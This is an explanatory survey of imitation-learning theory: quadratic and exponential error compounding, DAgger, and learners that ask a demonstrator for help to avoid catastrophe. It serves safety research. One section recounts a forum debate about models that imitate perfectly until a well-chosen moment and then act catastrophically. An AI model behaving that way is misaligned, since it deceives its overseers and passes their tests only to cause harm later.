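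Their setting is *tabular*, which means that there are finitely many states, S in total, and nothing learned about one carries over to another. The demonstrator also has a separate policy for each step, so the right action in a given state at step 3 may be wrong in the same state at step 4. They prove that every learner loses at least a constant times S·T²/n in some environment, as long as this is below T. Behavior cloning achieves the same rate when the demonstrator is deterministic, so no other learner can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

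The hard environment has one common state, a number of rare states that each turn up with probability 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of demonstrations, and a dead end. After the demonstrator's action, the next state is a fresh random draw. Any other action leads to the dead end, where there is no reward for the rest of the run. About 37 percent of the time, a given rare state at a given step appears in none of the demonstrations, so a learner that reaches that state at that step can only guess which action to take.

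With ten rare states, two actions and 1,000 demonstrations, the chance of a wrong guess is about 0.0018 per step. Over 100 steps, the learner loses 8.7 points on average out of a possible 100. Over 200 steps, it loses 32.8, nearly four times as much. Ten times as many demonstrations would cut the losses to roughly a tenth, but the losses would still grow with the square of the number of steps, T.

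Asking the demonstrator for help during training doesn't change how fast error grows. A learner that tries its own action reaches the dead end and learns nothing useful there, so it learns most by following the demonstrator, which yields the same data as a recording. Interactive methods such as DAgger achieve linear growth only where the demonstrator could recover from a mistake with little added error, and here even the demonstrator can't recover.

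Knowing how the environment responds to each action does help. In *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) study a learner that has this knowledge as well as the recordings. Such a learner can work out how to get back to familiar states, as a driver who understands steering can return to the road without having seen anyone do it. Its loss grows at most as S·T^1.5/n, and they prove that no method can improve on the exponent of 1.5 when there are three or more states.

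The lower bound depends heavily on having a separate policy for each step, so that examples from one step don't help the assistant learn another. But a clerk who handles complaints the same way on Monday and Friday gives the assistant many examples of one rule. A language model also uses the same parameters at every token. Foster and colleagues use this kind of sharing in the log-loss guarantees that avoid quadratic growth.

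### Continuous actions: small errors that grow

All of these bounds are useful only if the imitator often does exactly what the demonstrator would do. With continuous actions it practically never does. Turning the wheel to 3.02 degrees where the driver chose 3 counts as an error, so a network's error rate ε is practically 1 and the bound of T²ε is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner can recover a well-behaved function of one number to within about 1/n from n exact examples, yet has zero chance of hitting the right value exactly.

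Theorems for continuous actions therefore measure how far the imitator's actions are from the demonstrator's. The later effect of an error depends on whether the system shrinks or magnifies small displacements. Simchowitz and colleagues assume nearly the most favorable conditions possible. The system is *exponentially stable*, meaning the effect of any push fades exponentially, both when the demonstrator is in control and when nobody reacts to the push. The demonstrator is deterministic and smooth, so its actions change gradually with the state.

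They nevertheless construct a family of such problems in which small errors grow exponentially. Call a policy *simple* if it reacts only to the current state, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. Let δ be the distance between the imitator's and the demonstrator's actions, summed over the demonstrator's run, that a good learner can achieve with n demonstrations. In at least one problem in the family, every learner restricted to simple policies has an expected extra cost of at least a constant times 1.05^T·δ, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can bend.

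An error that grows by a factor of 1.05 per step doubles about every 14 steps. It grows about 130-fold over 100 steps and about 17,000-fold over 200. The result holds for every method that learns from the recordings alone, including methods that know the cost function. The large errors occur with a probability that does not shrink as T grows, so the result is not due to a few rare runs.

### Two systems that look the same in the recordings

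The proof uses two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. With one choice of the constants, they work as follows. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and the controller can add u to x and v to y at each step:

System A: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + v

System B: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + u, next y = 0.2y + v

If the controller does nothing, both systems return to zero. In system A, a positive x pushes y down, and the lower y pulls x back, which counteracts x's apparent growth of 40 percent per step.

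Each system has its own demonstrator. In the recordings that start near zero, x is exactly 0, and both demonstrators choose u = −0.6y and v = 0. This keeps x at 0 in both systems and shrinks y to a fifth at each step, so the recordings are identical. They don't show how either demonstrator would react to a nonzero x. The demonstrator for system A would subtract 1.4x, and the one for system B would add 0.9x.

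An imitator that copies what it has seen uses u = ax − 0.6y for some number a that the recordings do not determine. The term −0.6y cancels the effect of y on x, so each new x depends only on the previous one. At each step, system A multiplies x by 1.4 + a and system B multiplies it by −0.9 + a. For x to shrink in both systems, a would have to be below −0.4 for A and above −0.1 for B, which is impossible. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes x grow in magnitude by 15 percent per step in either system, so a displacement of 0.001 passes 1 within 50 steps.

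The learner could stay safe in both systems by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the demonstrator. If it copies the demonstrator's visible behavior, it loses the system's own protection, and it can't tell from the recordings what the demonstrator uses instead.

The argument still requires a way for x to become nonzero. In half of the runs, the system starts in a separate region, where the demonstrator's action depends on the state in a complicated way and brings x to exactly zero at the next step. A learner with n demonstrations can only approximate this action, so it misses zero by a small amount. Any smooth policy is nearly a straight line close to zero, so a single value of a describes how it reacts there.

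Simchowitz and colleagues also trained neural networks on their hard problem. With ordinary behavior cloning, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in actual runs rose, so choosing the policy with the lowest validation loss would have been a mistake. Purely random actions did better than every learned policy, because the system damped their effects.

### Ways out of the exponential

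The impossibility depends on the restriction to simple policies. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has a single coordinate, x. At each step, the system multiplies x by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. No smooth, fixed reaction to x works in both cases. A controller that alternates between subtracting 1.1x and adding 1.1x brings x to zero within two steps, whatever the sign. A controller with memory can infer the sign from the system's first response and cancel x from then on.

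Randomness can also help, provided it depends on the state. If a controller tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 1.1x, it has a 50 percent chance of bringing x to zero at each step, and x then stays there. After ten steps, x is still nonzero in only one run in 1,024, but in that run it has grown more than 2,600-fold. In the main construction, a broad class of smooth random policies provably still does worse than the training error would suggest, under a measure that gives more weight to large errors. However, the damage is much smaller than for simple policies, and it comes from rare runs.

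These tricks are relevant to the *diffusion policy*, a popular tool in robotics that generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Engineers usually justify it by the need to represent several ways of doing a task. In the simulations, it also did better than ordinary behavior cloning when a single demonstrator had only one way of acting.

Better recordings can also solve the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that ordinary behavior cloning works if the demonstrator's runs are spread widely enough over the nearby states. The error in a run is then at most the error on the demonstrations times a factor proportional to T, plus a term for poorly covered states. In the two-system example, a few recordings with a nonzero x would have shown which system it was.

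Imitation is harder in systems that are unstable without a controller. The error there has a proven lower bound of 2^T·δ, again up to a ceiling, for any learner and any policy, including random policies and policies with memory. At this rate, an error of one in a million becomes large after 20 steps. The proof requires more state coordinates for longer runs, about 30 for 20 steps. Since no policy learned from such recordings can be safe, only different data or interaction with the real system can help.

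### Action chunking and deliberate noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives practical guarantees for two of these ways to avoid exponential error growth. With *action chunking*, the imitator looks at the state, chooses several actions and carries them all out before looking again. Looking less often can help because the imitator's own feedback caused the explosion in the two-system example, although control engineers normally want as much feedback as possible. During a chunk, the imitator doesn't react to the displacement, and a stable system shrinks it. If the chunk is long enough, the displacement shrinks by more than the imitator's next decision can magnify it.

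Zhang and colleagues prove that, for systems that are stable by themselves, the squared error over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the demonstrations. Both errors are summed over T steps, so the total can still grow with the length of the run, but the bound adds no further factor of T. The chunks of actions can be fairly short, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The proof assumes that the chunks come from a policy that would be stable in some model of the system, which need not be accurate.

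When a simulated robot arm had to hang up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of predicted actions greatly increased the success rate. Training the network to predict many actions made little difference if it then carried out only the first. The robot's actions in this task are target positions for its hand. A fast low-level controller moves the hand there and corrects disturbances, so the system the imitator controls is stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

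For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues change the recordings instead. In some demonstrations, they add random noise to each action as the robot carries it out, but they record the action the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings include the demonstrator's corrections. Pomerleau's shifted camera images served the same purpose. The noise works efficiently because it enters through the actions, as the imitator's own errors do. The recordings therefore vary most in the directions in which the system magnifies errors most.

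When half of the recorded runs are noisy and half are clean, the squared error over a run is at most the squared error on this mixed data times a factor proportional to T, so error grows polynomially instead of exponentially. Under mild further conditions, the factor of T disappears once there is enough data. On HalfCheetah, a single round of noisy recordings did about as well as methods that repeatedly query the demonstrator. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the results at high noise levels, because the imitator then learned the noise as well.

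### Why discrete tokens are different

The exponential theorem doesn't carry over directly to a model that chooses among a finite set of tokens or commands. Such a model can make exactly the same choice as the demonstrator, which leaves no error for the next step to magnify. Suppose the clerk always writes "Dear" and the assistant gives "Dear" a probability of 99.9 percent. In 999 letters out of 1,000, the assistant writes the same word and continues from text identical to the clerk's, so the small difference in probability doesn't affect what follows.

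The T² bound therefore applies to discrete actions in every environment, even a chaotic one. It already counts every step after the first wrong choice at the maximum loss, so amplifying the error afterwards can't push the total above the bound. With continuous actions, the imitator is slightly off from the first step, and the outcome depends on how much the system amplifies or shrinks that error. An imitator choosing among discrete actions usually matches the expert exactly, but a single wrong token, such as a wrong digit in an account number, can do its full damage immediately.

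Converting continuous actions into tokens does not reliably prevent exponential error growth. If a robot's model rounds each steering angle to the nearest degree, it may choose the right token every time and still leave the robot slightly off the demonstrator's path. Simchowitz and colleagues note that these rounding errors can grow exponentially. Tokens rule out such growth only where choosing the right one reproduces the demonstrator's situation exactly, as when a model writes text or enters a command.

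## Learning from corrections: DAgger and learners that ask for help

When recordings lack examples of recovering from errors, engineers can ask the demonstrator what to do. In 2011, Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", a method for collecting these answers and training on them.

### How DAgger works

In the office, it would go like this:

1. The clerk works for a day, and the engineers train a first assistant on the recording by behavior cloning.
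2. The assistant works for a day by itself.
3. The clerk goes through the situations the assistant reached and writes down what she would have done in each.
4. The engineers add her answers to all the earlier data and train a new assistant on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, then keep the assistant that does best in test runs.

The clerk's answers in step 3 don't change what happened that day. The assistant continues after its own mistakes, so the data include the situations those mistakes lead to and how the clerk would recover from them.

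In a variant, the demonstrator takes some of the actions during the assistant's runs, with a probability that shrinks each round. The earliest assistants can be so poor that, without this help, they mostly reach situations no later assistant will encounter. Ross and colleagues found that the simple version, with no help after the first round, often worked best.

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell had already suggested training a separate policy for each step, in order, so that each policy learns in the situations the earlier policies lead to. This gives a similar guarantee, but a run of 100,000 steps needs 100,000 rounds of training, and engineers can't stop before the last round.

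### No-regret learning

Each new assistant changes the situations it will face, so ordinary learning theory, which assumes a fixed source of examples, doesn't apply. Ross and colleagues treat the rounds as a game from the theory of *online learning*. In each round, the learner chooses a policy, then receives a batch of labeled situations, and its loss is its error on that batch. The theory allows the batches to depend on the learner's choices in any way, even if an adversary picks them to increase the loss.

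*Regret* is the learner's average loss over the rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy, chosen after seeing all the batches. A *no-regret* learner's regret falls to zero as the number of rounds, N, grows. A learner that retrains on everything collected so far is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, which means roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. The regret then shrinks about as fast as 1/N.

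DAgger bounds the error rate of at least one assistant on its own runs, whereas behavior cloning only gives an error rate on the clerk's runs. Suppose some single policy would have had an average error rate of 0.001 over all the situations collected, and the regret after N rounds is 0.0002. The assistants' error rates, each measured in the situations that assistant reached, then average at most 0.0012, so at least one assistant has an error rate of at most 0.0012 on its own runs.

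The argument requires a policy that can imitate the clerk in all these situations, including the odd ones, which a simple model may not be able to do. The proof also doesn't directly cover neural networks, because their losses aren't strongly convex.

### Recoverability and the bound uTε

The total cost of the assistant's own runs depends on how much each error adds as well as on the error rate. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost of a run if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. u measures *recoverability*, and a small u means the demonstrator can easily repair any mistake.

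Imagine T + 1 versions of the same week. In one, the clerk makes every choice. In the next, the assistant makes the first choice and the clerk makes the rest, and so on until the assistant makes them all. Two neighboring versions differ only in who chooses at some step t. In both, the assistant has made every choice before that step and the clerk makes every choice after it. If the assistant's choice at step t is wrong with probability εₜ, it adds at most u·εₜ to the expected cost. Adding up the differences between neighbors gives

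imitator's expected cost − demonstrator's expected cost ≤ u·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = uTε

Here ε is the average error rate in the situations the imitator reaches.

Kääriäinen's example shows why it matters where one measures errors. The copying predictor errs with probability 0.001 when it receives the correct previous symbol, yet makes about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps on its own. A demonstrator who took over would write a zero at once, so u is 1. The predictor's error rate on its own runs is 0.284, so uTε is 284, which matches the number of mistakes. The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes for this predictor, but training on DAgger's data would reduce them. The data contain many cases where the previous symbol is wrong and the demonstrator's label is still zero, so the next predictor learns to stop copying. If it then errs with probability 0.001 whatever the previous symbol is, it makes one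 mistake in 1,000 steps on average.

The theorem requires many rounds. Any remaining regret is also multiplied by uT, so limiting its contribution to the cost to a constant takes about uT rounds, even with unlimited data in each. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires about u²T² rounds. Ross and colleagues expected that a finer analysis would lower this number, and their experiments used 20 rounds.

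### When mistakes cannot be undone

If the assistant deletes the archive on Monday morning and the rest of the week is worthless without it, the clerk can't repair the damage by taking over. Ross and colleagues point out that u is then close to T, so their bound uTε becomes about T²ε, the same as for behavior cloning.

A single irreversible action can make the bound far too loose, because u is the loss from the worst action in any situation the assistant might reach. Suppose the assistant makes ten slips a week that each waste a minute, and once in a million weeks makes one that wastes the whole week, or about 10,000 minutes. The expected loss is 10.01 minutes a week. With u at 10,000 minutes, the theorem's bound is 100,000 minutes, about ten times the length of the week. Summing the actual expected loss at each step, instead of replacing each loss with u, gives the right answer, but the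 engineers would need to know the chance of the slip that wastes the week, and they can't get that from the overall error rate.

If we count only disasters, a run scores 1 if it contains one and 0 otherwise. If some action causes an irreversible disaster, u is 1 and DAgger's bound on the added chance of disaster is Tε, the same as behavior cloning's. The two error rates refer to different situations, but corrections no longer improve how the bound depends on the length of the run. They improve the bound only if the clerk could still avert the disaster after any wrong action. If she would fail at most once in 1,000 times, u is 0.001 and the bound is a thousand times smaller. Foster and colleagues also prove that in some problems, corrections are no better than plain recordings.

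### The experiments of 2011

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human player demonstrated steering around a track floating in space, where karts that leave the road fall off. The imitator was a linear controller that chose a steering angle five times a second from a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labeled images.

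Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the player's laps were almost all alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. SMILe, a method Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010 that randomly mixes the policies from all rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move, while the imitator saw only features of the screen. Stages averaged about 4,250 units long, and DAgger's Mario covered about 3,000 before dying, finishing or running out of time (3,030 if the planner kept taking a share of the actions that halved every round, and 2,980 if it didn't). The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching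 one, so its recordings contained no example of getting away from a wall, and more recordings didn't help here either.

In the handwriting task, a program read words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue to the next. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82 percent of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trained with the program's own guesses, reached 85.5 percent. The gain was smaller than in the games, as one would expect when earlier choices affect only a small part of the input. An older method, SEARN, did about as well.

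These experiments used small models on short tasks, but they separate the effect of the kind of data from the effect of the amount. Both games also suited DAgger unusually well. The planner could label any number of situations, and the racing game returned the kart to the middle of the track after every fall.

### Costs, noise and handing over control

DAgger counts every disagreement with the demonstrator equally, which can lead to very bad policies. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a car near a cliff. Once the car is over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only minimizes disagreements may therefore do best by driving off the cliff immediately.

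Their alternative, AggreVaTe, learns from costs. The current imitator runs until a random moment and then tries some action. The demonstrator takes over for the rest of the run, and the engineers record the total cost from that action onward. The next imitator learns to choose actions after which the demonstrator would do well. The guarantee no longer contains u, because the costs in the training data already distinguish trivial slips from ruinous ones. However, somebody has to observe or estimate the cost of driving off the cliff.

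AggreVaTe also assumes that the imitator will be able to do what the demonstrator does next. Suppose a driver can take a short road between two cliffs or a longer, safe one. A skilled driver takes the short road without trouble, so the recorded costs favor it. An imitator that can't drive as precisely will learn to take the short road and will eventually fall off, even though it could have managed the long one.

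The noisy recordings of Zhang and colleagues, described in the previous section, produce some corrections without running an imitator at all.

Other methods hand control to the demonstrator when the imitator is uncertain. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) reviews several that did well in experiments. Zhang and Cho (2017) trained a second predictor to estimate how wrong the imitator was likely to be, and handed over control when the estimate exceeded a threshold. Menda and colleagues (2019) trained several imitators and handed over control when they disagreed too much. Hoque and colleagues (2021) noted that people would often rather help for one long stretch than for many short ones, so in their method the imitator takes back control only after its estimated error falls below a second, lower threshold. This takes more of the demonstrator's time in total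 but interrupts her less often.

### What the corrections require

With DAgger, the demonstrator has to judge situations she would never have created. The clerk may know how to close the month's accounts but not what to do with a ledger in which the assistant has merged two customers. In the theorem, whatever she writes down counts as correct. If her answer is poor, the assistant learns to imitate it, and u is also larger because it depends on how well she could recover.

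The imitator must also get into trouble before it can be shown how to recover. The kart trained with DAgger learned to stay on the track partly by going near the edge and over it. An assistant can learn from the clerk how to handle an overwritten ledger only after some assistant has overwritten one. The engineers could let it practice on a copy of the office, but the copy wouldn't contain real customers. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a sales representative who writes to potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might want.

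They say that all earlier theorems about imitation assumed an environment that restarts, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. In their setting, the environment never restarts, even during training. The learner starts with no data and must avoid serious mistakes while it learns, so it has to ask for help before it acts.

### A learner that acts only on agreement

Cohen and colleagues' imitator starts with a finite or infinite list of possible models of the demonstrator, with positive prior weights that sum to 1. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator uses Bayes' rule to shift weight toward the models that predicted her action well. The weights don't change when the imitator acts by itself, since its own actions give no evidence about her.

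At each step, the imitator ranks the models by weight and keeps the plausible ones. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it, where α is a small number the engineers choose. The imitator performs each possible action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

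Take the letter decision again, with three plausible models of the clerk:

| | Answer | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (the true one) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Model 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Assistant acts by itself | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 |

The assistant answers the letter with probability 0.80, forwards it with probability 0.10 and asks the clerk with probability 0.10. It never deletes the letter without asking her, because two of the models give zero probability to her deleting it. Including the cases where the clerk decides, the letter is answered with probability 0.89 and forwarded with probability 0.11.

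As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the assistant can't take any action on its own more often than the clerk would. When it asks for help, she chooses according to her own habits, so if it asks with probability θ, the overall probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times hers. In the example, forwarding reaches this limit, at 1.1 × 0.10 = 0.11. Log-loss training, by contrast, does little to discourage actions the demonstrator never takes.

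### Questions, KL and unlikely events

The theorems assume that the true model is on the list, with some prior weight w. Cohen and colleagues first show that it stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as the clerk's answers come from the true model, the inverse of that model's weight doesn't rise on average. It starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. This is why α should be much smaller than w.

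The limit on questions uses the constant

s = A·(24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of possible actions. If one cubes the probability of asking at each step and adds up the cubes over an endless run, the expected total is at most s. The assistant may go on asking forever, but less and less often. The expected number of questions in T steps is at most s^(1/3)·T^(2/3), so a run a thousand times longer allows only a hundred times as many.

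For the remaining results, the environment and the clerk must respond to an action in the same way whoever took it. The KL chain rule needs a similar condition. Given that the true model stays plausible, the reverse KL over T steps is at most

s^(1/3)·T^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w)

The exponent comes from the limit on questions, because the log of the ratio Q/P at each step is at most ln(1 + θ), which is less than θ. The average KL per step falls toward zero, whereas a constant KL per step would make the total grow in proportion to T. The total can still grow without limit, so over a long enough run the bound allows a total variation distance close to 1.

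Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem about *preserved unlikeliness*. If an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike the usual bounds on expected loss, the theorem doesn't require a limit on how bad the event can be.

### The toy run

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the learner with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each request, she sends her team four yes-or-no answers about the restaurant, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each answer, depending on the client. Three possible probabilities for each of the twelve combinations of client and answer give 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client leaves the agency if they can tell from the recommendations that someone has the wrong probabilities.

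In 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the assistant asked about 487 questions per run on average, and no client left. All the models agree on steps without a request. Requests come up on three steps out of eight, and the assistant asked a question on about 4 percent of those. After 1,000 steps in the run shown in detail, the assistant was still cautious. For one combination of answers, the plausible models gave probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, and the assistant used 0.11, though the true value was 0.22.

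The theorem guarantees far less than this. If all models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ and the limit on the expected number of questions is about 6 × 10¹⁹, much more than the 32,768 steps in the run. The example is also easy. The true model is on the list by construction, and the assistant's mistakes don't lead it into unfamiliar situations, because requests arrive at random whatever it recommends.

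### The last bound at a million steps

Write p for the chance of a disaster with the demonstrator in charge all the time, and x for the chance that the imitator's run contains one while the true model stays plausible. Any such run is at most (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)… times as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator, and this product is less than e raised to the sum of the θs. If the sum were always near its average, that would settle the matter. But the runs that end in disaster may be exactly those in which the imitator was uncertain for unusually long. The limit on questions holds only on average over all runs, so in a set of runs with probability x the cubes can add up to as much as s/x. Allowing for this gives

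p ≥ x · exp(−(T²s/x)^(1/3))

For a given p, the largest x that satisfies this inequality is the bound on the imitator's chance of disaster. The right side increases with x, and at x = 1 it equals exp(−(T²s)^(1/3)). The bound therefore falls below 1 only if

p < exp(−(T²s)^(1/3))

For a million steps, the cube root of T² is 10,000. The constant s can't be less than 72, its value with two actions and with both w and α equal to 1. Even then, p would have to be below e^(−41,600), or about 10^(−18,000). More realistic choices make it much worse. The table assumes two possible actions and sets α to a hundredth of w, which leaves a chance of up to 1 percent that the true model drops out:

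| Prior weight w of the true model | s | The bound says something only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 10⁹ | 10^(−4.3 million) |
| 0.001 | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 10^(−16 billion) |
| 0.000001 | 5 × 10³¹ | 10^(−160 trillion) |

If the clerk has a one-in-a-billion chance of deleting the archive over the run, the theorem gives no limit on the assistant's chance. Lowering the bound from 100 percent to 1 percent makes the exponent another 4.6 times as large.

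The result is much better for things the demonstrator would never do. If p is exactly zero, x is zero too, because the assistant acts by itself only if every plausible model gives the action some probability. The total chance of such a disaster is then at most α/w, however long the run, which is about five in a billion in the toy example. But this requires the demonstrator's probability to be exactly zero, and a person who works at a computer all day has some chance of clicking on almost anything.

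Part of the weakness is in the proof. When the assistant is certain to ask, θ is 1 and the proof allows for every action becoming twice as likely, even though the clerk makes the choice and the probabilities don't change. In a 2021 forum post about the theorem, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen said he thought the method could probably keep the chance of catastrophe within a small factor of the demonstrator's, but he hadn't proved it. He was 75 percent confident that the problem was the proof technique and not the algorithm.

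### The price of a small prior weight

In the discussion below the post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case in which the assistant has to ask many questions, and a better proof wouldn't change that. Suppose there are a million equally likely models of the clerk, and each false one agrees with her except at one moment, different for each model, when it predicts something catastrophic. The assistant can't tell which model is right, so it has to ask at each of those moments, and each answer may eliminate only one model. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen agreed and added that the bound he had proved was worse. With α set in proportion to w, s grows with the fourth power of 1/w.

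The two disagreed about how much this matters. Cohen argued that most false models are wrong about ordinary things. If half the remaining models mispredict the clerk's next action, her answer eliminates that half, and 20 such answers can reduce a million models to one. His paper similarly says that starting with a period of pure demonstration can greatly raise the true model's weight before the assistant begins to act. Christiano replied that the dangerous models are the competent ones, which imitate perfectly until a well-chosen moment and so survive ordinary tests.

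Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of safe learning, sketched a way to ask less often when the demonstrator is deterministic. The assistant acts if the total weight of the models favoring an action exceeds the weight of those against it by more than the dangerous models could weigh together. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions then depends mainly on the ratio of the dangerous models' total weight to the true model's weight. Christiano accepted this for deterministic demonstrators but thought the ratio might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.

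### When no model on the list is right

Everything so far assumes realizability, meaning that the true model is on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many settings, because any computational model of a person will differ from the person. In principle, the list could contain every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, with shorter programs getting more weight. But a program of 1,000 bits would then have a weight of around 10^(−300), and the guarantees would rule nothing out in any run that could ever take place.

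If the true model is missing, all the plausible models may share the same mistake, and the assistant then acts on it without asking for help. One commenter on the post expected this problem with neural networks. Networks trained in the same way can have the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that practical training searches for one good network and doesn't keep track of a large population of models and the weight given to each.

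Cohen replied that he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealized Bayesian reasoning, which is a fair description of the result. It proves that an imitator can begin with no data, never restart, ask for help less and less often, and still keep sufficiently unlikely events unlikely. It doesn't show that the imitator would ask rarely enough to be practical as an office assistant. Cohen and colleagues hope that an approximately correct model would be enough if it also gave disasters a low probability, but they haven't proved this.

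### Similar situations instead of weighted models

Later work replaces the Bayesian weights with an assumption about similarity. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor for help and aims to survive the whole run with nearly the same probability as the mentor. The paper assumes *local generalization*, meaning that applying the mentor's choice from one situation to a similar one adds a small risk proportional to the difference between them.

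This is not enough by itself. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks about a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long run, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the situations fall into 100,000 groups, and knowing the right action in one group doesn't help in the others. A learner that asks 10,000 questions in a run of 100 million steps leaves at least 90 percent of the groups unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of those. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of only one in 400,000, the learner makes some 45 million of them, so avoiding a catastrophe is practically impossible.

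The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense, so a form of realizability remains. The learner follows its best guess at her policy and occasionally asks for help at random. It always asks when the situation is too far from any in which she chose the action it is considering. As runs get longer, both the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, again without resets.

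The rates depend heavily on d, the number of features needed to describe a situation. In the 2024 theorem, ignoring constants and logarithms, the added chance of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/(2d+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4d+1)/(4d+2)). For a million steps and one feature, the added chance of catastrophe is 0.01, and the learner asks on 10 percent of its steps. With ten features, these figures rise to about 0.5 and 72 percent.

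## Guarantees on whole trajectories and the role of run length

Foster and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain conditions, plain behavior cloning has a guarantee that doesn't contain the length of the run, even though the imitator never queries the demonstrator. Their proof starts from whole trajectories, whereas the T²ε bound multiplies a per-step error rate by the square of the number of steps.

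### Each recording counts as one draw

Let Π be the set of candidate policies that training can choose from, and |Π| their number. Assume realizability, so that the clerk's own policy is one of the candidates. Log-loss training picks the candidate that makes the n recordings most probable. If Q is its distribution over trajectories, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

H²(P, Q) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n

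To prove this bound, we limit the chance that a wrong candidate wins. It can win only if it makes the recordings at least as probable as the clerk's true policy does. The product of Q/P over the n recordings is then at least 1, and so is the product of √(Q/P). For one recording drawn from P, the average of √(Q/P) is the sum of √(P·Q) over all trajectories, which equals 1 − H²/2. The recordings are independent, so the average of the product is (1 − H²/2)^n, which is at most e^(−nH²/2). By Markov's inequality, the candidate wins with at most that probability. For a candidate whose H² exceeds the bound, this is less than δ/|Π|. There are at most |Π| such candidates, so the chance that any of them wins is at most δ.

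T does not appear in the guarantee, because each recording counts as a single draw from P, however many steps it contains. The square root also keeps every average finite, even when a candidate gives some recorded action a probability of zero, which makes its log loss infinite.

### Disagreement is equally likely whoever acts

For a demonstrator whose choices are fixed, Foster and colleagues turn this into a limit on the loss of value:

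demonstrator's expected reward − imitator's expected reward ≤ 4R·H²(P, Q)

R is again the range of total rewards. The loss is at most R times the chance of any disagreement during a run, so the proof has to bound that chance. Covariate shift seems to make this difficult, because the recordings come from the clerk's runs and the loss occurs in the assistant's.

Imagine that the clerk works while the assistant privately notes at each step what it would have done. The chance that they agree all the way through is the sum, over all trajectories, of

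e(o₁) · p(a₁ | h₁) · q(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · p(a₂ | h₂) · q(a₂ | h₂) · …

If the assistant works while the clerk takes the notes, the environment receives the same actions as before for as long as they agree, so the product is the same with p and q exchanged. The chance of complete agreement is therefore the same in both arrangements, and so is the chance of at least one disagreement.

The chance of at least one mistake is the same whether the predictor receives the correct symbols or its own, but the average number of mistakes can differ. In Kääriäinen's example with ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the chance is 0.095 in both cases, while the average is 0.1 mistakes with the correct symbols and 4.7 with the predictor's own. Covariate shift changes only how much goes wrong after the first mistake.

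If the clerk's choices are fixed, the chance that the assistant departs from them during a run is at most H², the squared Hellinger distance. Any run with a departure has probability zero under P, so it adds its full probability under Q to the sum that defines H². Foster and colleagues have a factor of 4 because they use a looser inequality.

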